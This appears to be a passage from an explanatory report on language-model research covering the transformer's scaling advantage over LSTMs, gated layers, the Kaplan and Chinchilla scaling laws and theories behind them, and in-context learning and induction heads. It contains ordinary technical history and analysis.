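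Outsiders expected even less of the transformer. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 language researchers about the period. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered a workshop where Jakob Uszkoreit, who had proposed replacing recurrence with attention, cheerfully presented the design as a series of random decisions that worked absurdly well. She recalled that the audience mostly concluded, "This is all just hacks". Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, recalled that a research team considered looking into transformers that summer and dismissed them as a "flash in the pan". Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model of language, but he had not realized how much it could do with enough data.

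### An advantage that grows with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on web text and compared how much computation each design needed to reach the same loss. It measured loss above a floor of 1.9, its estimate of the part that no model could remove because text is not fully predictable. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to get within 3.4 of that floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

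They fitted a scaling law to each design, with *C* as the number of operations used in training:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The small difference between the exponents makes a large difference in computation. Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times more computation for the transformer and 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times more for the LSTM, so each halving multiplies the transformer's lead by about 18.

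Later improvements to the transformer did not behave this way. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four common changes made since 2017, to the activation function, normalization, position markers and learning-rate schedule, the exponent barely moved, from −0.093 to −0.089. They estimate that the later refinements they tested together cut the computation needed by a factor of less than 10, and that most cut it by a factor of less than 2. The savings also overlapped. At small scale, the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

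The largest transformers in these experiments had about 29 million weights, so figures for larger models are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the level of computation typical of 2023, tens of thousands of times more than their largest runs used, switching to transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. Other improvements, including a better balance between model size and data, bring the total to a factor of 3,360. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, that total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might reduce the transformer's advantage. The LSTMs may have done worse because the researchers, following an established recipe, cut off the backward pass after 32 tokens, although each training text had 128.

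Their result changes how to read an influential estimate of progress by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) used published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of this trend may come from one old idea whose advantage kept growing as companies spent more on training, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. The historical data cannot easily settle this because, of the roughly 90 statistical models Ho and colleagues tried, those that allowed for different or changing exponents fitted nearly as well as the one they chose.

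Evidence from larger models supports the general point. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) trained more than 100 models of ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion weights. The plain transformer improved fastest with scale, although other designs often beat it at a particular size. The best design at one size was often not the best at another, and some that did reasonably well when small had trouble improving as they grew. None of the ten was an LSTM, so the study does not confirm the size of the gap that Gundlach and colleagues found.

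In 2017 nobody could have worked out from the published results whether transformers improved faster with scale than rival designs, because Vaswani and colleagues tested two sizes of transformer but did not scale up the rivals. The experiment by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight graphics processors, so a similar one was feasible then. But someone would have had to suspect that transformers and their rivals might improve at different rates.

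### Gated layers and "divine benevolence"

A small change to the feed-forward layers shows how the field improved the transformer after 2017. A gated linear unit, which Yann Dauphin and colleagues had introduced in 2016, computes a second weighted sum of the inputs and multiplies an ordinary neuron's output by it:

ordinary neuron: *f*(first sum)

gated neuron: *f*(first sum) × second sum

If the sums are 3 and −2 and *f* is a ReLU, the ordinary neuron outputs 3 and the gated one −6. If the first sum is negative, both output 0.

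Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several kinds of gated layer in a transformer that filled in missing stretches of text. Gated layers need an extra set of weights, so Shazeer made them a third narrower to keep the total the same. The loss on held-out text was 1.677 with ordinary ReLU neurons, 1.645 with gated ReLU neurons, and 1.633 and 1.636 with two smoother gates. Using the smoother functions without a gate did not help, while keeping the gate's multiplication but removing the nonlinear function gave 1.648. The improvement clearly came from the multiplication. Shazeer did not try to explain why it helped, and attributed the success of gated layers, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

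*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes to the transformer. Three gated versions reached losses of 1.807 to 1.834, lower than the plain transformer's 1.865, while several more elaborate redesigns did worse than the plain one. Most leading open models now use gated layers.

*Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) offers an explanation from the mathematics of approximation. With one input, the graph of an ordinary ReLU network is made of straight segments. A gated neuron multiplies two sums that both contain the input *x*, which produces an *x*² term, so the graph of a gated network is made of curved segments, which follow a smooth curve more closely. Queiruga derived that doubling the number of neurons should cut the error to a quarter for ordinary networks and to an eighth for gated ones.

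In experiments on one smooth curve, the error fell in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power −2.18 for ordinary networks and −3.12 for gated ones, close to the predicted −2 and −3. Queiruga then used the theory to design a new unit that multiplies three sums, and hoped for the predicted power of −4. The measured power was about −3.5, still better than the gated unit's. On a dataset of California house prices with eight inputs, gated and ordinary networks improved at the same slow rate. Queiruga warns that the effect may not dominate in large models on real data.

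A rival explanation is that gates speed up training. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, studied two-layer networks in the limit of very large width, where a fixed table determines how training proceeds. Each entry measures how much learning from one example changes the output for another. They found that a gate multiplies each entry by the similarity of the two inputs, so learning from one example interferes less with unrelated ones. This lowers κ, the ratio of the table's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Each training step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − 1/κ, so halving the loss may take 69 steps when κ is 100 but takes at most 7 when κ is 10.

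In experiments with image and language models, Lyu and colleagues found that gated networks fitted their training data faster, but did about as well on new data as ungated networks with the same training loss. They conclude that gates mainly speed up optimization. If gates did only that, their advantage should fade with enough training, whereas an advantage in what the network can represent should persist. Shazeer's figures fit a mixture of the two. The best gated version led ReLU by 0.055 after about 65,000 training steps and by 0.044 after eight times as many.

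Large models give little support to the faster scaling in Queiruga's theory. Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes, including a gated activation, and the scaling exponent hardly changed. Tay and colleagues compared ten designs, including a gated transformer, and the plain transformer improved fastest with scale. As of 2026, attribution for gated layers is secure, but the mechanism has two partial explanations, and faster scaling, the prediction that would matter most to developers, has not held up so far.

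### What the 2017 reasons leave unexplained

Parallel training saves time, and it let companies use far more computation than they could have with LSTMs. But Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, not hours, so parallel training cannot explain the lead they measured. Attention takes fewer operations than recurrence on short texts, but that is not enough to explain the lead either, because the number of operations in the transformer's feed-forward layers grows with width at the same rate as in a recurrent layer.

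Of the original reasons, only the short paths between tokens could still explain a better exponent. Nobody has derived −0.093 or −0.067 from path lengths, or shown that lengthening the paths in a transformer would turn one exponent into the other. The 2017 explanation predicted that distant words would be easier to connect, but it is an open question why this should become more valuable as models grow, even on texts of 128 tokens.

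Vaswani and colleagues also displayed attention heads that seemed to connect "its" to the noun it referred to, and others that linked a verb to the distant words completing its phrase. They described these behaviors as apparent and did not test whether the translations depended on them. Later researchers tested what particular heads do, especially while studying how transformers learn from examples in a prompt, an ability that the 2017 paper does not mention.

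Without a theory of exponents, developers still have to choose designs by trial. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design could do worse than its rivals in small experiments and better in large ones. Since no theory predicts the scale at which it would overtake them, finding such a design means paying for large runs of candidates that did worse in small ones.

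## Did scaling laws predict progress without explaining it?

The most influential scaling laws, from 2020, correctly implied that loss would keep falling smoothly as language models grew. They fitted the measurements closely but were wrong about how to divide computing power between model size and data. Several theories now explain why loss follows such curves, but they differ on what would change the curves.

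### Learning curves before 2020

Researchers were extrapolating learning curves long before language models were large. In the early 1990s, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to pick the best classifier for a task without training every candidate on the full dataset. They trained each one on smaller samples and fitted a formula to its errors:

error on new data = *a* + *b* / *n*^α

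Here *n* is the number of training examples and *a* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose *a* is 1%, and a classifier's error rate is 5% after 1,000 examples and 3% after 4,000. The error above 1% has halved, from four percentage points to two. Another fourfold increase in examples should halve it again, so we can expect an error rate of about 2% after 16,000 examples.

In 2001 other researchers found similar curves in language processing. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found them in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition, and titled their paper *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. Smooth improvement with scale was therefore no surprise by 2020, so it meets the report's test of whether researchers expected the result.

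### The formulas of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Their loss was the natural logarithm of 1/*p*, averaged over the text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3. They fitted three formulas, each for the case where only one resource is scarce:

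loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / number of weights)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / number of training tokens)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / computing power)^0.050

Computing power is measured here in petaflop-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The third formula gives a loss of 2.37 with 10 petaflop-days and 2.11 with 100. Every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. In this example, the typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 9% to 12%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or about a million, times as much computing power.

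The formula relating loss to computing power held over about eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Kaplan and colleagues varied size, data and shape separately, which gave them good evidence that scale caused most of the improvement.

They also worked out how best to divide a given amount of computing power between model size and training text. Computing power is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the best model size grew as computing power raised to the exponent 0.73. With ten times as much computing power, it was therefore best to train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

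### Thermodynamics without statistical mechanics

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of the mechanism behind any of their 2020 scaling laws. They compared the formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to molecules. Physicists later derived that law from the motion of molecules, using statistical mechanics. Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a similar "statistical mechanics" underlying the "thermodynamics" they had observed. Without one, they warned, it was hard to know when to trust the formulas.

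They also warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which technologies are driving it.

The formulas even contradicted each other. Under the 2020 rule, the amount of text grows so slowly that the formula for data lets loss fall only as computing power to the power −0.03, while the formula for computing power predicts a faster fall, with an exponent of −0.05. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the two curves would meet at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must break down at or before that point. They described it as many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher, a language model that DeepMind built in 2021, used about 6,700 petaflop-days.

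### Chinchilla

The 2020 rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had 530 billion. All three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with 16 billion weights, and concluded that existing large language models were much too big for their computing budgets. They estimated in three ways how best to divide computing power between model size and training text. In one, they fixed the amount of computing power, trained models of many sizes with it and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best model size grew as computing power raised to an exponent of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, compared with an estimate of 0.73 in 2020.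 With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the computing power should go into a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text.

Their third method fitted a formula with a separate term for each kind of shortage:

loss = *E* + *A* / (number of weights)^α + *B* / (number of tokens)^β

*E* is the loss that no model can get below. With the fitted constants, Gopher's loss is about 0.27 above *E*, of which 0.22 comes from too little text and only 0.05 from too few weights. A model with a quarter of the weights and between four and five times the text needs about the same computing power, but its loss is 0.23 above *E*, with 0.14 from too little text and 0.09 from too few weights.

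Hoffmann and colleagues trained that smaller model, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also did better than Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks in another collection. The researchers had derived the result from the formula before they measured it, so this was a clear success at prediction. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a slightly different training algorithm and a different way of splitting text into tokens, and the researchers had only two comparable runs at this scale.

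Some of the statistics behind the new rule were weak. The third method gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which partly reconstructed the data, disputed the reported intervals. Refitting the reconstructed data moved the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, which agrees better with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results held under sizable changes to the inputs of the analysis, so the new rule has fared better than the one it replaced.

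### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 study's error to its learning rate schedule. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model. A model that they judged after a small amount of text had barely begun this reduction, so its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule matched to that amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best model size.

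Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and several others. Using more than 900 training runs, they reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each step, and *R*², which is 1 when the points fit the formula perfectly.

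| Step | Exponent | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Last layer included in size and computing power | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| Training settings tuned for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.997 |

The last layer of a language model turns its final numbers into a probability for each possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left out this layer's computation, which understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Counted that way, a network with 5 million weights would appear to have half a million and one with 900 million would appear to have 810 million, so a 180-fold increase in size would look like a 1,620-fold increase.

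Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models would have done best with about that much text or less, so they had to be trained on more than they needed just to finish warmup. As a result, the amount of text a model needs seemed to start high and grow slowly with model size.

The last correction mainly concerned batch size. Kaplan and colleagues had used about half a million tokens per step, which left small models with only a few hundred steps. They noticed this and adjusted for it with a formula that lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73, but the other two problems remained.

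Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the old rule's failure to learning-rate schedules that didn't match the length of training. Matching them moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues then reached 0.50 without decaying the learning rate. So Hoffmann and colleagues had found the right rule but were mistaken about why the old one failed.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by using the loss formula from the Chinchilla study to simulate what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured with their small models and their way of counting weights. The simulated exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the fitted constants they used. In a small experiment with real models, changing only how weights were counted moved the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74.

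Pearce and Song treat the counting as the main cause of the error, while Porian and colleagues attribute much of it to warmup and training settings. They disagree partly because they were explaining different numbers. Pearce and Song reproduced the adjusted 0.73, and Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88. Both groups agree that the learning-rate schedule was not the cause. Surveys haven't settled on a cause, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still traces the error to extrapolation from the early, unfinished part of training.

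Kaplan and colleagues left out the weights that handle the vocabulary because, without them, models of different depths followed a single trend. This improved the fit of their formulas, but it also made their advice worse.

### Theories based on the data

Simon and colleagues ask why loss follows a power law and what sets the exponent, and answer, "We still do not know." They report that no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the dataset and the network design. But researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which attribute the power law to the data.

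Suppose predicting text requires knowing many features, such as words, facts and rules of grammar, and that the feature at rank *i* comes up in proportion to 1/*i*^1.5. A model with room for *m* features learns the *m* most common ones and gets the rest wrong. The total frequency of the rest is proportional to 1/*m*^0.5, so a model with four times the room has half the loss. In general, the exponent for loss is the exponent for frequency minus one. Under this theory, the loss follows a power law only because the frequencies do, and different data would give a different exponent.

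A related theory, from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, attributes the small exponents to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. If the data lie along a line, ten times as many examples shrink the gaps between neighbors to a tenth of their size. If the data vary in ten dimensions, the gaps shrink only to about four-fifths.

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn discrete skills, each either present or absent, in order of usefulness. In an artificial task made up of many small problems, their networks learned each problem abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. If language models learn the same way, the smooth curve is a sum of many small jumps, which fits the warning by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 that smooth improvement can hide large qualitative changes. The total follows a power law only if the frequencies at which the skills are needed also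 follow one.

The best evidence for theories of this kind is an exponent derived from language statistics before any comparison with models. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues derived one in 2026, obtaining 0.14 to 0.19 for how loss falls as the amount of data increases. This agrees with the early part of language-model training, but later the loss falls faster, with an exponent of about a third.

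### Superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed a cause that depends much less on the data. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, as directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. For directions spread evenly through *m* dimensions, the square of the overlap averages about 1/*m*. Doubling the model's width therefore halves this interference, and should halve the part of the loss that comes from it.

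They tested this in a small network that compresses features and reconstructs them. One training setting controlled how many features the network stored. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did, as the theories in the previous section imply. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for three quite different patterns of feature frequency. The 1/*m* rule failed only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

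They then fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width across four families of open language models, close to the predicted 1. Token frequencies in these models' text fall roughly as 1/rank. If tokens are the features, the theory without superposition predicts an exponent near 0, so the measurement favors superposition.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider this evidence suggestive but incomplete. The measurements of overlap come from the last layer, and a matching exponent does not identify the cause of the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how loss changes with width or feature statistics. Wider models in these families are also usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues had no theory of depth, so they had to assume that the loss from limited depth behaves much like the loss from limited width.

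### Fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine superposition with two newer results into a single hypothesis:

loss = *E* + *a* / (training time)^(1/3) + *b* / width + *c* / depth

Training time here is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Liu and Gore attribute the exponent of one third to softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident about the next token, the slopes shrink in a way that doesn't depend on the details of the data. Liu and Gore attribute the depth term to layers that do similar work, whose errors partly average out. Under this hypothesis, the exponents are the same for all large language models, and the data and design change only the constants *a*, *b* and *c*.

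Much of the Chinchilla result follows. The number of weights is roughly proportional to width² × depth. When width and depth grow together, it grows as the cube of the width, so the loss from limited size falls as the number of weights to the power −1/3. The amount of text is roughly proportional to training time if each token appears once, so the loss from limited text falls with the same exponent. Because the exponents are equal, the number of weights and the amount of text should grow in the same proportion, each as the square root of computing power. The loss above the floor then falls as computing power to the power −1/6, so ten times the computing power would remove about 32% of that loss.

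The evidence is strongest for the time exponent. Liu and Gore fitted it in four models from the open Pythia family and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. For the exponent on the amount of text, the reconstructed Chinchilla data give 0.37, and the original fit gave 0.28. Width and depth are harder to test. The Pythia models cover a narrow range of sizes, and in the Farseer family, width and depth always grow in proportion, so nobody can separate their effects.

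The formula also implies a best ratio of width to depth, about 64 for the Chinchilla models, and real models are close to it. But any ratio between about 20 and 180 increases the part of the loss above the floor by less than 5%. Developers had also already found good shapes by trial and error, so the agreement is weak evidence for the formula.

Other measurements fit less well. The exponent for computing power should be about 0.167. The refitted Chinchilla constants give 0.178, but Porian and colleagues found about 0.1, and Gundlach and colleagues, discussed above, found 0.093 for transformers. The two lower values came from much smaller models, and Liu and Gore claim their formula only for large, well-trained ones. They suggest that the data determines the exponents early in training and softmax determines them later. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because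 a wrong exponent can always be explained by saying the model was too small.

So the grade for explaining the mechanism rises from a fail in 2020 to a partial pass in 2026. Training language models on text with altered statistics could help decide between the theories. The exponents should change if the data determine them, but only the constants should change if Liu and Gore are right.

### What a formula without a mechanism allows

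A fitted formula can safely be used for predictions close to the measurements it was fitted to. Porian and colleagues used theirs to choose the size and settings of a model with 901 million weights, trained with about three times as much computation as any run in the fit. The model's loss matched the predicted curve. Such predictions are valuable when a developer can afford only one large run.

The formula also leaves out the cost of running a model after training. The Chinchilla study led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that developers now often train small models on far more text than this, because a small model is cheaper to run once millions of people use it.

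Formulas that agree closely near the measurements can give very different predictions further away. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula had no floor, although they knew that the loss could not fall to zero. For a model with a loss of 2.4, their formula gives a loss of 2.14 with ten times the computing power, while a formula with a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.178 gives 2.20. It would take careful measurement to tell these apart. With a million times the computing power, the formulas give 1.20 and 1.85.

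Such failures do not show up in the quality of the fit. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the faulty 2020 method, its fit had the highest *R*² in their table. The last layer, the long warmup and the large batches distorted the results for small models, but less and less as models grew. Together they changed the slope of the line while leaving it nearly straight, and developers then extended it to models more than a hundred times larger than any Kaplan and colleagues had trained. A theory that gave the exponent independently could have exposed the mistake before anyone paid to train those models.

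The lack of a mechanism still makes it harder to decide what to do as new text runs short. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers needed much larger datasets. Liu and Gore argue that the loss falls mostly because of additional training steps, so repeating good text could work nearly as well as adding new text once a dataset is large and varied enough. The existing curves cannot settle this because in nearly all the runs behind them, models read each token about once, so text and training steps increased together.

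## Was in-context learning expected, and is it explained now?

In-context learning is a model's ability to do a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. OpenAI researchers expected this ability to grow with scale, and GPT-3's results confirmed this in 2020, but they could not explain how it worked. Researchers have since traced the mechanism almost completely for one narrow kind of task. They still cannot predict which tasks a new model will learn from a prompt.

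### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

A prompt might contain these lines:

- The food was cold → blim
- We laughed all evening → dax
- The waiter ignored us → blim
- What a wonderful view →

A capable model continues with "dax". Nothing in its training text connected "dax" with pleasant experiences, so the connection must come from the prompt.

The idea behind this ability predates GPT-3. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI trained to predict the next token of web pages. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks because web pages contain demonstrations of them. For example, one page in their training data quoted a man who disliked the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum", so a model that predicts "parfum" there has translated a word.

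To get translations from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wrote several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then an English sentence with nothing after the equals sign. The model scored 5 BLEU from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. From French to English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated pairs. The researchers had foreseen this kind of ability, but even these scores surprised them, because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

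In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that such results were far worse than those of models trained for each task. GPT-2 had correctly answered only 4% of the questions in one standard set. But they noted that loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, and that lower loss usually went with better performance on other tasks. Because in-context learning depends on skills stored in a model's weights, they thought it "plausible" that this ability would grow strongly too.

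"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested in-context learning with eight models, from 125 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-3 correctly answered about 30% of the questions in the set on which GPT-2 had done poorly. On trivia questions it got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. Across 42 benchmarks, the benefit of examples grew with model size. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tasks, and was barely better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

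A hypothesis published alongside its confirmation is weaker evidence of foresight than one published earlier. But according to the paper's list of contributions, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish "initially predicted" that a giant language model would keep improving, and Alec Radford first showed that language models learn from examples in a prompt. OpenAI also committed about a hundred times as much computing power to GPT-3 as to GPT-2, which few companies would do without expecting a large gain. In-context learning was therefore more clearly expected than the transformer was, although nobody had forecast how well it would work on any particular task.

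The original explanation was "meta-learning", the idea that training on varied text gives a model many skills and a general ability to spot patterns, which it then uses to adapt to a prompt. Brown and colleagues did not test this account, and they acknowledged that they could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from a prompt or only recognized tasks from its training. They reasoned that it must have learned translation in training but might have learned to unscramble words from the prompt. They called the study of how in-context learning works "an important unexplored direction". The mechanism was unknown in 2020, but they did not propose a wrong one, as the inventors of batch normalization had.

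### Recognizing the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out the recognition view mathematically. Their example is a prompt with the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In their account, the model has learned from biographies and other documents what kinds of text exist, and the examples are evidence about which kind this is. Bayes' rule gives the update:

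probability of a task given the examples ∝ probability of the task beforehand × probability of the examples under that task

Suppose a sentence of this form gives an occupation 90% of the time and a nationality 10% of the time, and that each example is ten times as probable if the task is nationalities as if it is occupations. One example raises the probability of nationalities from 10% to about 53%, two raise it to 92%, and three to 99%. A few examples are enough because the model only has to select a task it already knows.

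Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions become as good as possible as examples accumulate, even though prompts don't look like ordinary text. A prompt may jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, whereas a real biography would continue with the first person's occupation. The proof assumes that a fairly simple random process generates all documents, that the model has learned this process perfectly, and that the task in the prompt is among those in the training data. They also tested the idea on artificial text in which a hidden topic runs through each document, and found that the hidden topics were crucial. Both transformers and LSTMs trained on this text learned from examples in the prompt, so the ability does not require a transformer.

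The theory is only about the data, so it does not explain one of their results, that larger networks were better at in-context learning even when their training loss was the same. This result also weakens the argument for GPT-3 that in-context learning would improve as loss fell.

### Do the labels in the examples matter?

If a prompt only helps a model recognize a familiar task, wrong answers in the examples might do little harm. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the example labels with random ones and found that performance on classification tasks fell only slightly. This fits the Bayesian account, since Xie and colleagues had proved that the inputs alone can carry information about the task. But the labels in such tasks are usually ordinary words such as "positive", so a model can often answer from their meaning, regardless of how the examples use them.

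Swapping the labels separates the two influences. If every complaint in the prompt has the label "positive", a model that follows the examples and one that follows the word's meaning will give opposite answers. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found that only large models followed the examples. Gao and Gao repeated the test on four models from one family in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). The table shows the probability each model gave the answer that fits the examples on a typical prompt, divided by the probability it gave the other answer.

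| Weights in the model | Labels with their usual meaning | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| 1.7 billion | 27 | 1.2 |
| 4 billion | 220 | 1.4 |
| 8 billion | 850 | 2.9 |

In the smallest model, the examples and the meanings of the words influence the answer about equally, so swapping the labels cancels the effect of the examples. In the largest, the examples outweigh the meanings. Brown and colleagues had suggested that models might both recognize old tasks and learn new ones, and these results support that. Larger models rely more on learning, so an experiment on a small model can give a misleading picture of a large one.

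### Why ordinary text might teach it

Nobody trains language models specifically to learn from prompts, so the incentive must come from the training text. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues proposed that one source is burstiness, the tendency of rare items to appear in clusters. The name "Dursley" is rare in English but appears over and over in a Harry Potter book. Looking back at earlier text in the book helps a model with such a name much more than storing facts about it in the weights.

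Chan and colleagues tested this on networks that learned to label images. The networks relied more on in-context learning and less on stored knowledge when similar images came in clusters, when images within a class varied more, and when the labels of classes kept changing. Only a distribution with a few very common classes and many rare ones, like that of words in natural language, encouraged both kinds of learning at once. Because the experiments used image labeling, the results may not hold for language.

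Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, later ran related experiments and found that language models learn to copy patterns only if repetition in their training data is both frequent and informative. They varied how often a token reappears and how reliably the same token follows it each time. In one series they trained 60 small models. When 10% of tokens were repeats of this kind, the models learned to copy patterns if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less. When it followed only 10% of the time, the models did not learn to copy patterns, however often tokens reappeared.

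### Induction heads

The part of a transformer that does this copying is called an induction head. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, and the model has to predict what comes next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this sequence to explain how two attention heads in different layers cooperate:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. C now carries a mark that means "B came before me".
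2. At the final B, the induction head's query looks for tokens with that mark. The first B and the final B both follow A, and the second A follows C, so only C matches.
3. The induction head copies C's identity forward, which makes C the more probable next token.

The procedure works for any tokens, even in combinations that never occurred in training. It normally needs at least two layers, because the marks have to exist before the induction head can search for them.

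Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that heads like this might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. They studied 34 transformers, and in those with more than one layer this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, a typical correct token late in the text is about 1.5 times as probable as an early one. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to appear as a bump in the loss curve.

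The change improved some predictions and harmed others. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when it reappeared. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". Copying heads should cause both effects.

Networks with only one layer do not normally form induction heads or show the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each token's key could include the token before it, one-layer networks showed the jump too, and deeper networks showed it earlier. In small networks made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

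They had no such ablations for their largest models, and they rated their evidence for those models as correlational. Some other change, such as learning to combine layers at all, might have produced both the heads and the jump. They stated these doubts when they published the hypothesis, which made it easier for others to test.

### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues found a formula for the timing. They trained models with various batch sizes and context sizes and fitted this law:

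*N* = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

*N* is the number of training tokens after which induction heads begin to form, *B* is the number of text sequences in each batch, and *C*, the context size, is the number of tokens in each sequence. With a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, *N* is 574,000 × 5.7 × 13.9, or about 46 million tokens, which takes about 2,800 training steps. Doubling the batch size to 32 raises the number of tokens by about 55% but cuts the number of steps by more than a fifth, because each step then covers twice as much text.

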